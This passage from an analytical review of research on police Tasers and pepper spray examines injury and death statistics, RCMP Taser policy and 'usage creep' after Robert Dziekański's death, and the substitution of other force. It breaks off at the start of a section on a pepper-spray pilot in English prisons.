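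Studies disagree partly because they differ in whether they count dart punctures as injuries. MacDonald's team excluded minor punctures where the records allowed it, and Terrill and Paoline suggested that such exclusions might partly account for the more favourable results of earlier studies. Engel, Smith and colleagues (2013) responded to this point in *A Quantum of Force*. Counting punctures can change a study's conclusion, since the figures Ba and Grogger cite suggest that it more than doubles the Taser's injury rate.

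The choice of comparison also explains some of the disagreement between studies, but not all of it. In the 12-agency model, the odds of injury with a Taser alone work out to about a fifth of the odds with hands-on force alone. Terrill and Paoline compared the same two types of force and found that injury was more likely with the Taser. The rest of the disagreement must come from how the studies counted injuries, which agencies they covered or how they built their models.

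Vague comparison groups can make findings about Tasers confusing. Three studies in the review found that suspects' risk of injury was 65 to 87 percent lower with a Taser than with "all other use of force", while a fourth, by Maguire (2021), found it nearly 14 times higher. But Maguire's corresponding ratio for physical force was nearly 32, so Tasers looked less harmful than physical force in that study as well, and the comparison group must have contained force that hardly ever injured anyone. Nielsen and colleagues note that studies often didn't fully define this group.

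The review's average injury rates for suspects, weighted by the number of incidents, also change greatly with the choice of studies.

| Type of force | All studies | Higher-quality studies |
|---|---|---|
| Pepper spray | 20.2% | 6.0% |
| Taser | 24.5% | 26.8% |
| Baton | 30.4% | 40.7% |
| Physical force | 59.4% | 31.4% |
| Police dog | 43.4% | 95.7% |

Across all studies, the Taser injures less than half as many people as physical force does, but in the better studies the difference is under five percentage points. Only two of the 19 articles clearly excluded dart punctures, so the Taser figures probably include many trivial wounds. Pepper spray has the lowest injury rate in both columns.

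Pepper spray also does better than Tasers on serious injuries, a measure that Taser punctures affect less. Petersen, Koper and colleagues (2024), in *Less-Lethal Weapons and Civilian Injury in Police Use of Force Encounters*, analysed 2,348 incidents from 17 US agencies in which officers used a less-lethal weapon. They estimated that if officers had used pepper spray in every incident, 4 percent would have led to hospitalisation or death, compared with 13 percent for Tasers, 16 percent for impact weapons and 37 percent for dogs. The study did not compare these weapons with hands-on force, and only 26 of the 99 agencies approached supplied data. It also counted incidents involving both a baton and a Taser as baton incidents, which could make Tasers look safer by excluding some cases in which they failed.

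These comparisons may explain why Tasers didn't measurably benefit suspects in Chicago, where they seem to have replaced mostly intermediate force. That category includes pepper spray, and Tasers compare worse with spray than with any other alternative. A department whose officers already use spray has less reason to expect Tasers to reduce suspect injuries than one whose officers rely on batons and dogs.

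### Tasers used alone or with other force

The same research group found better results for officers. Paoline, Terrill and Ingram (2012), in *Police Use of Force and Officer Injuries*, separated incidents in which officers used only a Taser from those in which they also used other force. The study covered more than 12,000 incidents, according to *Eugene Paoline*, a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance. Officers who used only a Taser were injured less often than those who used only physical force or only another weapon. But the study also found that some combinations of a Taser with other force made officers more likely to be hurt.

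When officers use only a Taser, it is usually because the Taser worked, so this comparison overstates its benefit. Suppose officers try a Taser first in 1,000 encounters. It works in 700, and an officer is injured in 5 percent of those. In the other 300, a fight follows and an officer is injured in 30 percent. The injury rate is 5 percent when officers use only a Taser, but 12.5 percent across all the encounters in which they tried one. If an officer is injured in 15 percent of encounters that start with bare hands, the Taser's apparent advantage shrinks from 10 percentage points to 2.5.

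Officers also often combine Tasers with physical force. *Suspect and Officer Injuries Associated With Modern Police Use of Force* covers 503 force cases over one year, of which 86.1 percent involved unarmed physical force and 59.6 percent a Taser. At least 45.7 percent of cases must therefore have involved both, or about three-quarters of those with a Taser. Some of the physical force may only have been holding a person down for handcuffing. Still, results for Tasers used alone don't describe the typical Taser case in this study.

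Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing encounters according to the tool the officer tried first, regardless of what happened next. This would attribute the consequences of a failed Taser use to the Taser. But police records would need to show the order of events, and most of the 12 agencies in the pooled study didn't even distinguish between firing the darts and pressing the device against the body.

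### Having a Taser and using one

A department deciding whether to buy Tasers needs to know what happens when officers carry them, including in encounters where they don't draw them. Taylor and colleagues come closer to answering that because they compared seven agencies that adopted Tasers with six that didn't. The figures below are shares of force incidents after adoption.

| Outcome | Agencies with Tasers | Agencies without |
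|---|---|---|
| Officer injured | 8% | 20% |
| Officer injury needing medical attention | 8% | 16% |
| Suspect injured | 26% | 43% |
| Suspect severely injured | 5% | 7% |
| Suspect injury needing medical attention | 40% | 53% |
| Suspect injury sent to a hospital or clinic | 16% | 36% |

After adjustment, Tasers were associated with odds of injury more than 70 percent lower for officers and more than 40 percent lower for suspects. The study found no difference in officers' severe injuries or hospital visits, or in suspects' deaths. The estimated reduction in suspects' odds of a hospital visit depended heavily on the model, at 52 percent in one and only 11 percent in another.

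Within the agencies that had Tasers, using one was associated with 76 percent fewer officer injuries but more suspects going to hospital. Taylor and colleagues think police may have sent suspects there as a precaution, as national guidelines from the researchers' own organisation recommended. The table gives this some support, because more suspects appear to have needed medical attention than were injured. *Injuries associated with police use of force* (Bozeman and colleagues, 2018) also found that hospital visits were a poor guide to harm. Of 78 suspects admitted to hospital after police used force, 59 were admitted for reasons unrelated to the force.

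### Whether total injuries fell

Taylor and colleagues measured injuries as a share of force incidents, so that share could fall without total injuries falling if Tasers led to more uses of force. A 40 percent reduction in the odds would lower a suspect injury rate of 43 percent to about 31 percent, and total suspect injuries would then rise only if force incidents grew by more than 38 percent. Chicago's estimated initial rise was 10 percent, well below that threshold, but the Washington State Patrol's was 74 percent in a comparison without controls. Force incidents would have to nearly triple before total officer injuries rose. If the adjusted estimates are right, Tasers therefore probably reduced total officer injuries in these agencies, but the result for suspects is less certain.

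The researchers collected data on every force incident at each agency for about four years, so they could compare the number of incidents in the two groups before and after adoption. That would replace this calculation with a direct measurement.

Injury rates fell in Orlando and Austin after police adopted Tasers, according to the National Institute of Justice. The rate for suspects fell by more than 50 percent in Orlando and 30 percent in Austin, while the rate for officers fell by 60 percent in Orlando and 25 percent in Austin. Force incidents also fell in Austin, so total injuries must have fallen there. Force incidents rose in Orlando, but total suspect injuries would still have fallen unless incidents more than doubled. Neither city had a comparison group, however.

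| Study | What the researchers compared | Could it detect a rise in total injuries? |
|---|---|---|
| MacDonald and colleagues, 12 agencies | Force incidents with and without a Taser | No |
| Terrill and Paoline; Paoline and colleagues | Taser incidents and incidents with other force | No |
| Petersen and colleagues | Incidents with different less-lethal weapons | No |
| Taylor and colleagues | Injury rates in agencies with and without Tasers | Only with a separate count of incidents |
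| MacDonald and colleagues, Orlando and Austin | Monthly injury figures before and after adoption | Yes, but not its cause |
| Ba and Grogger | Injuries per 100 officers, relative to sergeants | Yes |

The studies marked "No" cover only encounters in which officers used force, so they can't detect injuries added by new uses.

Dilution only partly explains why Chicago's results for suspects look worse than those of other studies. Even per incident, the share of suspects injured there stayed at about a quarter. Chicago's results for officers, however, are consistent with most of the other evidence on adopting Tasers. The evidence that Tasers protect officers is therefore stronger than the evidence that they protect suspects.

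### Serious injuries

Unlike many police records, medical studies can distinguish a dart puncture from a brain injury. Bozeman and colleagues examined 914 suspects on whom three mid-sized US police agencies used force in 2011 and 2012. Sixteen had moderate or severe injuries, mostly associated with guns and dogs. None of the 504 Taser uses caused such an injury. Given the margin of error, the true rate for Tasers could be as high as 0.9 percent, so the study rules out frequent serious harm but would probably have missed a risk of one in a thousand.

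An earlier study by the same lead author, Bozeman and colleagues (2009), covered 1,201 people shocked with Tasers. Physicians reviewed police and medical records and found that most injuries were mild, such as punctures and bruises. Nielsen and colleagues report that the rare serious injuries included bleeding in and around the brain and rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle that can damage the kidneys. Head injuries are a danger because people whose muscles have locked can't use their hands to break a fall. The risk therefore depends on where officers use the weapon, and the National Institute of Justice recommends banning its use where a fall would be especially dangerous, such as in a high place or beside traffic.

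Case reports describe other ways Tasers can injure people. *Intracranial Penetrating Taser Dart Injury* (Riba, Samones and Dukes, 2025) describes a healthy 52-year-old man with a dart through his skull. He left hospital before surgery and later said someone had removed the dart outside a medical setting, with no complications that he knew of. *Thoracic Compression Fracture as a Result of Taser® Discharge* (Tyagi, Gill and Felton, 2017) describes a 23-year-old man who had three broken vertebrae after a shock. These reports show that such injuries can happen, but not how often, because doctors publish cases that are unusual.

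### The heart and repeated shocks

The most disputed medical question is whether a Taser can stop the heart. Doctors have reported a case in which a man shocked with a Taser developed ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping blood. In 2012, the cardiologist Douglas Zipes published an article on cardiac arrests and deaths after Taser shocks. Kroll and colleagues responded in the same journal two years later, asking in their title whether the link was coincidental or causal.

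Experiments on volunteers haven't settled the dispute. *Human Health Risks of Conducted Electrical Weapon Exposure* (Baliatsas, Gerbecks and colleagues, 2021) reviewed many of them. In one, eight police and prison officers received a five-second shock, which affected acidity and stress markers in their blood no more than an 18-metre sprint did. In another, 13 volunteers did worse on tests of mental functioning but recovered within an hour. Axon funded both experiments, as well as 13 of the 22 studies that the reviewers considered at higher risk of bias.

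The funding is a reason for caution, but the choice of volunteers is a bigger limitation. A trial with eight healthy officers would almost certainly miss a danger that affected one person in a thousand. It also couldn't show how a shock affects someone with heart disease who has taken cocaine and has just been fighting. A medical panel convened by the National Institute of Justice concluded in 2008 that the safety margins for healthy adults might not apply to small children, elderly or pregnant people, or people with diseased hearts. It added that some of those who died after a shock had been normal, healthy adults.

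Less is known about repeated or prolonged shocks. Most volunteers received only five or ten seconds of current. One study in the 2021 review used up to 30 seconds and linked prolonged exposure to a mild build-up of lactic acid in the blood. The 2008 panel called the medical risks of repeated exposure unknown. The National Institute of Justice notes that deaths associated with Tasers often involve several shocks, and advises officers to reassess the person after each standard five-second cycle and stop after three cycles.

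That pattern doesn't prove that the extra shocks were responsible. Officers usually shock someone again because he is still struggling, and a long struggle also strains the heart. But the limit is a sensible precaution while the risk remains uncertain, especially since each further shock follows one that failed to end the encounter.

### Deaths after a shock and deaths from a shock

Counts of Taser deaths vary because some include every death that followed a shock, while others include only those that a medical examiner blamed on the weapon. By 2009, when Taylor and colleagues wrote, Amnesty International had documented more than 245 deaths after Taser use. Baliatsas and colleagues cite a Reuters database that includes 163 deaths that autopsies linked to the Taser. In *The use of TASER devices in UK policing* (2022), Bleetman, Hepper and Sheridan consider the weapon relatively safe if police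 use it lawfully, but acknowledge that it is suspected of contributing to a small number of deaths.

Estimates of the death rate from Tasers depend on which deaths are attributed to the weapon. In Bozeman and colleagues' 2009 study, two men died after collapsing following an intense struggle with police, one 5 minutes and the other 20 minutes after the shock. One had an enlarged, weakened heart and cocaine in his blood, and the other had taken antipsychotic drugs. The medical examiner ruled out the Taser as a contributing factor in both cases. The rate is one in 600 if both deaths are counted and zero if the examiner was right. The delays partly support the examiner, since an electrically triggered cardiac arrest would normally cause collapse within seconds, but they don't rule out a smaller contribution from pain and exertion.

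Estimates of the death rate also differ widely. Dividing Axon's claimed 4.5 million field uses by the 163 deaths gives about one death per 28,000 uses. Petersen and colleagues recorded two deaths in about 1,700 Taser incidents, or one in 850. With so few deaths, the true rate in those agencies could be as low as one in 7,000. The researchers had also chosen agencies with relatively many police shootings, where encounters may be more dangerous. The lower estimate is also uncertain, because it relies on the manufacturer's count of uses and on medical examiners recognising the Taser's role.

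The low end of the earlier rough estimate, 310 lives saved in three years by averting shootings, is higher than the 163 deaths, even if Tasers caused all of them. But that estimate was probably too high and the death count may be too low, so the comparison can't establish how many lives Tasers save on balance.

Nielsen and colleagues report that Lee and colleagues (2009) found sudden deaths in custody without lethal force were 6.4 times as common in the year after police adopted Tasers as they had been before. This is a reason for concern, but such deaths are so rare that a few can greatly change the rate. A department with one death in the five years before adoption and one in the year after would record a fivefold increase. Police may also have adopted Tasers when they were already facing more violent or intoxicated suspects.

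The National Institute of Justice has called for a study that matches deaths in custody that involved Tasers with deaths that did not. This could reveal differences between the two groups in drug use, illness and the length of the struggle. But to find out whether a Taser makes death more likely, researchers would also need to include people who survived similar struggles, and compare the proportion of people shocked among those who died and those who survived.

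Police officials typically argue that most people who died after a shock would have died anyway if officers had arrested them by hand. This may be true where the alternative was a violent struggle, but it is much less plausible where the officer could have kept talking, because the person would have faced neither the shock nor the struggle.

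## Use on people who offer little resistance, and the rules that limit it

A Taser is most likely to add force when an officer could have kept talking or used only a hold. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national force and the local police in much of the country, is a well-documented example. It loosened its Taser rules over six years, then tightened them after a man died.

The RCMP authorised Tasers in December 2001, after tests on volunteers and a six-month field trial. Officers could use them to "subdue individual suspects who resist arrest, are combative or suicidal". They first had to consider other ways of calming or subduing the person, and they couldn't use the weapon for crowd control. *RCMP Use of the Conducted Energy Weapon (CEW)* (2007), a report by the Commission for Public Complaints Against the RCMP, the force's civilian watchdog, describes how these limits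 changed. In 2004 the RCMP began requiring officers to recertify every three years instead of every year. It also deleted the sentence on crowds and replaced its specific conditions for Taser use with a reference to its general model for handling incidents.

That model sorts behaviour into five classes. It grouped the Taser with pepper spray as an "intermediate device", which officers could use from about the middle of the "resistant" class upwards. The commission wanted the RCMP to move the Taser up to the level of the baton.

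| Class | Typical behaviour | Taser allowed in 2007? | Taser allowed under the commission's proposal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Complies willingly | No | No |
| Non-cooperative | Defies officers verbally, refuses to leave | No | No |
| Resistant | Pulls away, pushes away, runs | Yes, except at the low end | No |
| Combative | Punches, kicks, threatens assault | Yes | Yes |
| Death or grievous bodily harm | Attacks with a knife or bat | Yes | Yes |

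The commission described the Taser as a weapon for cases where officers would otherwise have considered lethal force, and said its use had since spread to people who merely resisted, which it called "usage creep". But the 2001 policy already covered suspects who "resist arrest", so the RCMP never formally reserved the Taser for near-lethal situations. The bigger change was that the RCMP dropped the policy's other conditions on using the Taser and left more to each officer's judgement.

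### Why the threshold fell

The commission explains this by saying that the RCMP put too much weight on two principles in its model: the best strategy uses the least intervention necessary, and the best intervention causes the least harm. Some force experts considered the Taser safer than a thumb lock, although the model ranks the thumb lock well below the Taser. An officer who agreed with them could reasonably conclude that the Taser was the mildest tool available whenever she needed any force.

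*R. v. Hannibal* was a 2003 Canadian case against an RCMP officer charged with assault over a Taser incident. Expert evidence included the view that pressing the device against someone's body was equivalent to the lowest degree of physical force, but the judge noted that experts disagreed about where the weapon ranked. She found the force unnecessary and inferred that the officer had come to see the Taser as a "panacea" during his training. She also pointed out that an officer can't adjust the pain of a Taser the way he can adjust the pain of a hold.

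The commission had made 22 findings on complaints that officers had used or threatened to use Tasers, and seven went against the RCMP. Officers in these cases often treated behaviour as more serious than it was, or kept shocking people who had stopped resisting. The commission had also seen cases where an officer used the Taser first, without considering a hold. Some senior officers who reviewed such cases found nothing wrong, although the head of the RCMP called the conduct "totally inappropriate".

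British Columbia's police complaint commissioner defended a wider role for Tasers than Amnesty International wanted. Amnesty had collected reports of US police using them on unruly schoolchildren and people who argued. The commissioner shared many of Amnesty's concerns about accountability but thought it had played down the danger of unarmed people, who may be larger, stronger or trained to fight. That danger is a good argument against limiting Tasers to armed attackers, but a much weaker one for using them on someone who is only pulling an arm away.

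### What the counts show about usage creep

RCMP Taser reports nearly tripled from 567 in 2003 to 1,583 in 2007. This is weaker evidence of usage creep than it appears, because the number of Tasers in the field also roughly doubled, from 1,432 to 2,840. If officers had used each device as often as in 2003, there would have been about 1,120 reports in 2007.

Much of the remaining rise came from incidents in which officers drew the Taser without shocking anyone. The number of incidents with a shock rose from 499 to 1,135, only about 15 percent more than expected from the growth in the number of devices. The RCMP had also widened its definition of "use" to include cases where the weapon's presence helped officers take control, so officers had to report more incidents of this kind.

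Changes in reporting also distorted the figures for the years in between. In June 2004, the RCMP stopped requiring officers to send most Taser forms to headquarters, and the recorded total for that year fell by more than half. It restored the requirement in 2005. The commission believed officers were still under-reporting, and concluded in its final report (2008) that the data were too poor to support any of the policy changes since 2001. It couldn't determine whether officers were using Tasers in a larger share of encounters, because the RCMP didn't know how many officers were certified at any one time.

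A rising count also can't show that officers were using Tasers in less serious situations, but the details of the incidents are more informative. Among the 4,234 reports the commission analysed, the typical subject was an unarmed man between 20 and 39 who had probably been drinking. Ninety reports involved someone aged 16 or younger, and officers shocked children as young as 13.

### What officers wrote about the people they shocked

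The commission's review of 2008 (2009) looks most closely at resistance. Its analysts read the narratives in 1,106 Taser reports and sorted the circumstances into their own categories, which were narrower than the RCMP's. "Combative", for example, meant people who were fighting officers or trying to injure them. People who only seemed about to attack, by clenching their fists or taking a boxer's stance, were categorized separately as "threat cues". The table covers the 1,016 reports in the main categories.

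| Circumstances | Reports | Incidents with a shock | Share with a shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combative | 360 | 258 | 72% |
| Actively resistant | 171 | 99 | 58% |
| Threat cues | 119 | 32 | 27% |
| Non-compliant | 95 | 40 | 42% |
| Fleeing | 90 | 46 | 51% |
| Weapon present or expected | 83 | 17 | 20% |
| Suicidal | 57 | 31 | 54% |
| Other | 41 | 7 | 17% |

About half of the shocks were used on people who were fighting. Another 35 percent were used on people who were actively resisting, running away or not complying. Active resistance included bracing against a police car and holding the arms under the body to avoid handcuffs. Officers are most likely to have used a Taser instead of less force, or where they would otherwise have used none, on people in this second group.

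Officers rarely reported using the Taser on someone who had done nothing but disobey. In 83 percent of the non-compliance cases, the narrative mentioned something more worrying, such as hidden hands, a sudden movement or a weapon. That leaves about 16 reports of simple disobedience, including any in which the officer drew the Taser but didn't use it.

But the analysts took the narratives at face value. An officer who has shocked someone has an obvious reason to mention that she couldn't see one of the person's hands. The reports also date from the year after a notorious death, when officers knew that outsiders would read them, so they may be a poor guide to 2005 or 2006.

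In the 2008 narratives, the person was combative or actively resisting in 93 percent of the incidents where officers used only drive-stun mode, which the RCMP calls "push-stun". The narratives therefore don't support the commission's earlier suspicion that this mode was especially prone to usage creep, which it had based on how often officers applied it more than once. Officers more often fired the darts at people who fled or refused to comply, partly because those people were out of reach.

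### Young people, mentally ill people and prisoners

Sixty-two of the 2008 reports involved people aged 13 to 17, 21 of whom received a shock. Running away was usually the most direct cause. The commission found nothing in the narratives to suggest that these young people posed an unusually high risk, yet officers claimed that the Taser had avoided lethal force in two-thirds of the cases.

Mental health calls and calls about suicidal people made up 173 reports, and 96 of them ended in a shock. People had weapons in 60 percent of these cases, but most were using them to harm themselves. Officers sometimes used the Taser to stop someone who had begun to self-harm, or after long negotiations had failed. In other cases the Taser made matters worse because a disoriented person struggled to understand what was happening.

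Officers became less likely to shock people in the following year, but the decline was smaller in mental health cases. The commission's review of 2009 (2010) found that officers shocked someone in 49.6 percent of mental health incidents, compared with 39.2 percent of the others. A rule based on threat may be especially hard to apply to someone holding a knife to his own throat, because he is in grave danger but may not be threatening anyone else.

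In 2008, police cells accounted for 91 reports and 48 shocks. Among the people shocked there whose behaviour the analysts could classify, two-thirds were combative. Even so, the commission thought officers tolerated less disobedience in cells than elsewhere, and suggested that by then the officers "had simply had enough". A prisoner in a locked cell usually can't escape or reach the public, so officers can often wait.

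Other counts are less detailed. The British Columbia Civil Liberties Association (BCCLA, 2009) pointed to nine apparently non-combative people in one of the RCMP's quarterly reports. The Commission for Public Complaints Against the RCMP's *RCMP Use of the Conducted Energy Weapon*, which covers 2010, reports that officers classified 10 percent of the people in Taser incidents as cooperative. That figure includes incidents in which officers only drew the Taser. Some of the people classified as cooperative may have had a weapon nearby or started cooperating when they saw the Taser.

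### What the officer would otherwise have done

None of these reviews can show whether Tasers raised total force, because they establish how much people resisted but not what officers would have done without a Taser. If an officer shocked a man bracing himself against a police car, the shock might have replaced a painful hold or pepper spray, or it might have added force where ten more minutes of persuasion would have worked.

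Like the English figures, the reviews leave out encounters that officers settled by talking. The RCMP answers more than 2.5 million calls a year, and in 2010, 597 incidents involved a Taser, about one for every 4,200 calls.

In one question on its form, the RCMP asked officers whether using or threatening to use the Taser had avoided lethal force. The share of officers answering yes rose from under 10 percent in 2002 to 54 percent in 2008 and 62 percent in 2009. Taken literally, the 2008 answers would mean that Tasers spared nearly 600 people from lethal force that year.

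The commission didn't believe the officers' answers. The narratives contained no case of active resistance that would have led to lethal force, and at most two in which officers might have used lethal force to stop someone from escaping. Many officers seemed to have misunderstood the question, and the RCMP stopped analysing the answers. Any estimate of lives saved that relies on officers ticking a box may be unreliable for the same reason.

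### Laziness or prevention

Alpert and Dunham's "lazy cop syndrome" fits the cases in which RCMP officers never considered a hold. It also fits the cases in police cells that the commission described, although frustration may explain those better than laziness.

In the RCMP's 2008 data, officers shocked the person in 45 percent of Taser incidents when alone and 52 percent when colleagues were present. This doesn't fit well with the theory that officers mainly used Tasers to save effort, since one might then expect those working alone to use them most readily. More officers probably attend the more dangerous calls, so the figures don't refute the theory, but they do suggest that a shortage of officers wasn't the main reason for the shocks.

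Defenders of early use reply that a quick shock can prevent a fight. A man who pulls his arm away may throw a punch a moment later, and by then the officer may be too close for the darts to work well. The RCMP reasoned similarly about people it believed were in "excited delirium", a disputed diagnosis involving extreme agitation. Its policy suggested that firing the darts might be the best way to gain control quickly, so that the person could get medical help before exhausting himself. The commission worried that officers would treat the diagnosis as permission to fire, even if the person wasn't violent.

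The argument for prevention depends on how often mild resistance turns into a fight. Suppose an officer can either shock a man who pulls away or try to hold him, and if the hold fails, she has to strike him and the encounter counts as a strike. With the invented weights used earlier (1 for a hold, 3 for a Taser and 5 for a strike), shocking everyone who pulls away reduces weighted force only if more than half of them would otherwise have been struck. If the officer would otherwise try talking instead of a hold, that share must exceed 60 percent. Both thresholds rise if the Taser sometimes fails.

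Some fights surely start with a person pulling an arm away, but it seems unlikely that most people who do this would go on to fight so hard that an officer had to strike them. Waiting also gives the officer time to learn whether the person is dangerous. The case for using a Taser early is stronger when there are specific signs of an attack, but the 2008 reports suggest that even then threatening to use it is often enough. Nearly three-quarters of the incidents with such signs ended without a shock, though some of those people might have backed down without seeing a Taser.

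### After the death of Robert Dziekański

In October 2007, four RCMP officers confronted Robert Dziekański, a Polish immigrant who was behaving erratically at Vancouver's airport. They shocked him five times, according to CP24, a Canadian news channel, and he died at the scene. Television networks in Canada and abroad broadcast a video of the encounter. A commission later found the Taser use "inappropriate" and the officers' explanations not credible (Keller, *Taser use on Dziekanski ‘inappropriate,’ officers ‘not credible’*, 2009).

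The RCMP then tightened its rules in stages. It brought back annual recertification soon after the commission's first report in December 2007, but hadn't moved the Taser to the baton's level by the following June. On 18 June 2008, it told officers to use the weapon only when a threat to officer or public safety made it necessary, according to *RCMP commissioner William Elliott's remarks on changes to taser policy*. It issued a revised written policy in February 2009.

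| Year | Incidents with a shock | Taser drawn but not used | Share with a shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 514 | 96 | 84% |
| 2006 | 900 | 231 | 80% |
| 2007 | 1,135 | 448 | 72% |
| 2008 | 563 | 543 | 51% |
| 2009 | 276 | 418 | 40% |
| 2010 | about 200 | about 390 | about 34% |

The share of Taser incidents without a shock rose mainly because incidents with a shock fell by more than 80 percent. After a brief rise in 2008, officers threatened people with Tasers about as often as they had in 2007. If they had simply replaced shocks with threats, there should have been hundreds more threats each year. The commission's statement that officers were increasingly using Tasers as a deterrent therefore does not seem to describe the change well.

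The decline was also steeper when the person had no weapon, which is where a threat-based rule should have the most effect. Between 2008 and 2009, reports in which the person had no weapon fell from 707 to 329, while those with a weapon fell from 399 to 306. Another 61 reports from 2009 had no coded answer. Even if none of those involved a weapon, reports without a weapon fell by 45 percent, compared with 23 percent for those with one. Officers may also have become more careful to record weapons that justified what they did, so the true difference could be smaller.

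### Rules or publicity

Publicity could have caused much of the decline. CP24 wrote that the figures suggested officers had become more cautious after the public outcry. Officers who had seen colleagues condemned nationally had good reason not to use their Tasers, even when the policy allowed it.

Officers appear to have changed their behaviour before the instruction of June 2008. At the 2007 rate, they would have shocked people in about 525 incidents between January and mid-June of 2008, leaving only about 38 of the year's 563 incidents for the remaining six and a half months. That is an annual rate of about 70, far below the 276 recorded in 2009. Publicity is a plausible cause of the earlier decline, but so are the commission's criticism and the RCMP's earlier changes to training.

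The rules may still have kept use low. Shocks fell by another half in 2009 and about a quarter in 2010, though public attention to the video may also have contributed, because a public inquiry and the commission's findings kept the case in the news. An RCMP spokeswoman credited the 2009 decline to a new policy based on the inquiry's recommendations, according to Truth Not Tasers (2010), a campaign blog that reproduced news coverage. The safety instruction of 2008 and the written policy of early 2009 both came early enough to have contributed.

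A third explanation is that fewer officers could use the weapon. The RCMP had trained 9,132 officers by December 2007, but only 2,860 were certified in 2010, possibly because many didn't recertify each year. If all the trained officers were still carrying Tasers in 2007, the number of carriers fell by more than two-thirds, which could explain the entire fall in reports.

The drop in the number of carriers couldn't account for the entire fall in shocks. If all 9,132 officers were still certified in 2007, there were about 12 incidents with a shock per 100 carriers that year and about 7 in 2010. If some had let their certification lapse by 2007, the earlier rate was higher and the fall per carrier was larger. The RCMP also owned more Tasers in 2010 (about 3,400) than in 2007, so a shortage didn't cause the fall. So officers who still carried the weapon seem to have become more reluctant to use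 it.

Comparing the RCMP with other Canadian forces could help separate the effect of rules from that of publicity, because officers across the country saw the same video but their forces changed policies at different times. If shocks fell everywhere in late 2007, publicity would be the likelier cause. If they fell in each force when its own rules changed, the rules would explain more of the decline.

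### Whether officers turned to other force

A fall in Taser use reduces total force only if officers don't replace Tasers with equally or more severe force. In 2007, the commission complained that the RCMP had done little to find out how Tasers affected its use of other weapons. A new reporting system, fully in place by 2010, covers strikes, batons, pepper spray and gunfire as well as Tasers. It might show whether use of these other kinds of force rose later, but it provides no baseline from before the rules changed.

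Edmonton's municipal police introduced new Taser rules in 2009, and use in "stun mode" fell by 58 percent that year, CBC News (2010) reported. Baton use rose from 41 to 60. A police inspector told the city's police commission that the rules might explain the decline in Taser use, but cautioned that the baton figures were small. If the underlying rate of baton use had not changed, a difference at least this large would occur by chance in about 7 percent of such comparisons. The increase is therefore a reason to check whether officers used batons in place of Tasers, but it doesn't establish that they did.

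How likely officers are to substitute other force for the Taser depends on where the department sets the new threshold. If it moves the Taser to the same level as the baton, officers may still use it on anyone they could lawfully strike. They lose it only against people who resist less, and they can still use holds, pepper spray and talking with them. Such a rule should prevent officers from using the Taser where they would otherwise have used less force or none, while still letting them use it in place of greater force. A stricter rule, under which officers may use a baton but not a Taser, would encourage them to hit people.

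Officers may also avoid the Taser more than the rule requires. They might find a baton easier to justify after a scandal, or might let their certification lapse and have no Taser when they need one. In the invented department described earlier, replacing the loose rule with the strict one cut weighted force from 290 to 170. If officers then went back to striking all ten people for whom the Taser had replaced a strike, the total would rise to 190. The strict rule can therefore greatly reduce total force even if officers use the baton more, provided the loose rule had produced many new Taser uses.

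Chicago's long decline in Taser use leaves the same uncertainty. Officers there now rarely use pepper spray either, so few seem to have switched to it. The recent rise in holds and takedowns could mean that officers use their hands where they once used a Taser, or only that they report such force more fully. The stricter draft order of 2025 came too late to have caused the decline.

The greatest risk of a strict rule is more shootings. Ferdik and colleagues found a correlation between looser Taser policies and fewer fatal shootings, which is a reason to watch for this. The RCMP's 2008 instruction still allowed officers to use a Taser on someone attacking them, so it probably left them an alternative to gunfire. A department could check how a rule change affects its use of force by publishing monthly counts of shootings, baton strikes, spray, holds and Taser use that start at least two years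 before the change, alongside the same counts from a similar department that kept its old rules.

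## Pepper spray, prison sprays and military non-lethal weapons

Police, prison officers and soldiers have all used irritant sprays, which, like Tasers, could raise or lower overall force. A spray is milder than a baton or a bullet, but it works at a distance and takes little skill, so an officer may prefer it to wrestling or arguing with someone.

### Spray in policing

Many US police departments adopted pepper spray in the 1990s. The most favourable result comes from Baltimore County, Maryland, where assaults on officers fell by about 3.2 per month after the spray was introduced. Researchers tracked assaults over time to see whether the number changed at that point. This method can account for an existing trend, but not for anything else that changed at the same time. The study measured assaults on officers, not how often officers used force.

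Kaminski and colleagues say that drawing a spray often deters assaults, which researchers call the "Velcro effect". Buttle (2006) agrees, but found the same effect when officers prepared to use their batons, and concludes that people respond mainly to an officer's aggressive, controlling manner. If so, some of the assaults that spray prevented could have been prevented without it.

The evidence on injuries is weaker. The National Institute of Justice funded a before-and-after study of three North Carolina police agencies. Injuries to officers and suspects fell after the agencies introduced pepper spray, as did complaints of excessive force, according to a reprint of the institute's report on Police1, a trade site. But the data couldn't establish that spray caused the fall in officer injuries in Charlotte and Winston-Salem, or in suspect injuries in Winston-Salem, according to a second reprint,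 on Corrections1. The agencies identified injuries in different ways, and each changed its method over time.

A British police trial of CS spray, a different irritant, gives a better idea of what officers used spray for. The prison service for England and Wales summarised it in *PAVA in Prisons Project: Evaluation Report* (2018), which the Prison Reform Trust, a charity, published with its own criticisms. Police used their batons 70 times at each of the trial and control sites. At the trial site, they also sprayed CS 726 times and drew it without spraying 381 times.

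If the sites were otherwise alike, CS spray replaced hardly any baton use. It may have replaced punches or holds, which the summary doesn't count, and any remaining uses would be additional force. Even if every spraying had replaced a hold, weighted force would have risen, because the officers in Garner and Maxwell's survey rated chemical agents as more severe than holds.

The prison service's review also cites a US study in which officers reported significantly more force incidents when they had pepper spray. The researchers concluded that officers were spraying people they would otherwise have used no force on. As in Chicago, some of the increase could instead be due to reporting rules.

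How a department ranks pepper spray affects which kind of force it replaces. One US police department first grouped spray with batons and stun guns, then a year later moved it down to the level of punches, kicks and pain compliance. Under the first, stricter rule, the social characteristics of officers and suspects did not affect whether officers used spray. After the change, male, college-educated and veteran officers were more likely to choose it over hand-to-hand techniques. Personal preference may have mattered more once the rules gave officers more choice.

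Most US jurisdictions rank spray above a verbal command but below hands-on force, while most European police forces rank it above unarmed physical force, according to the same review. The medical argument for the US ranking is that the pain of spray usually passes within an hour, while a struggle can break bones. But the ranking also lets officers spray someone who is only refusing to obey. A Dutch study found that some officers did not regard pepper spray as force. In the Dutch police pilot, 11 percent of people became more aggressive after officers sprayed them, and spray often provoked people who had not been aggressive before. Spraying someone who is only arguing could therefore start a fight.

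### The pilot in four English prisons

PAVA is a synthetic pepper spray. The prison service gave it to officers in four men's prisons for a pilot that ended in mid-2018, and compared those prisons with four similar ones without it. Officers could use PAVA only to defend themselves or someone else against an actual or impending attack that threatened serious harm, and only if they had no other reasonable option. They drew it in 50 incidents.

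| Type of incident | Drawn only | Sprayed |
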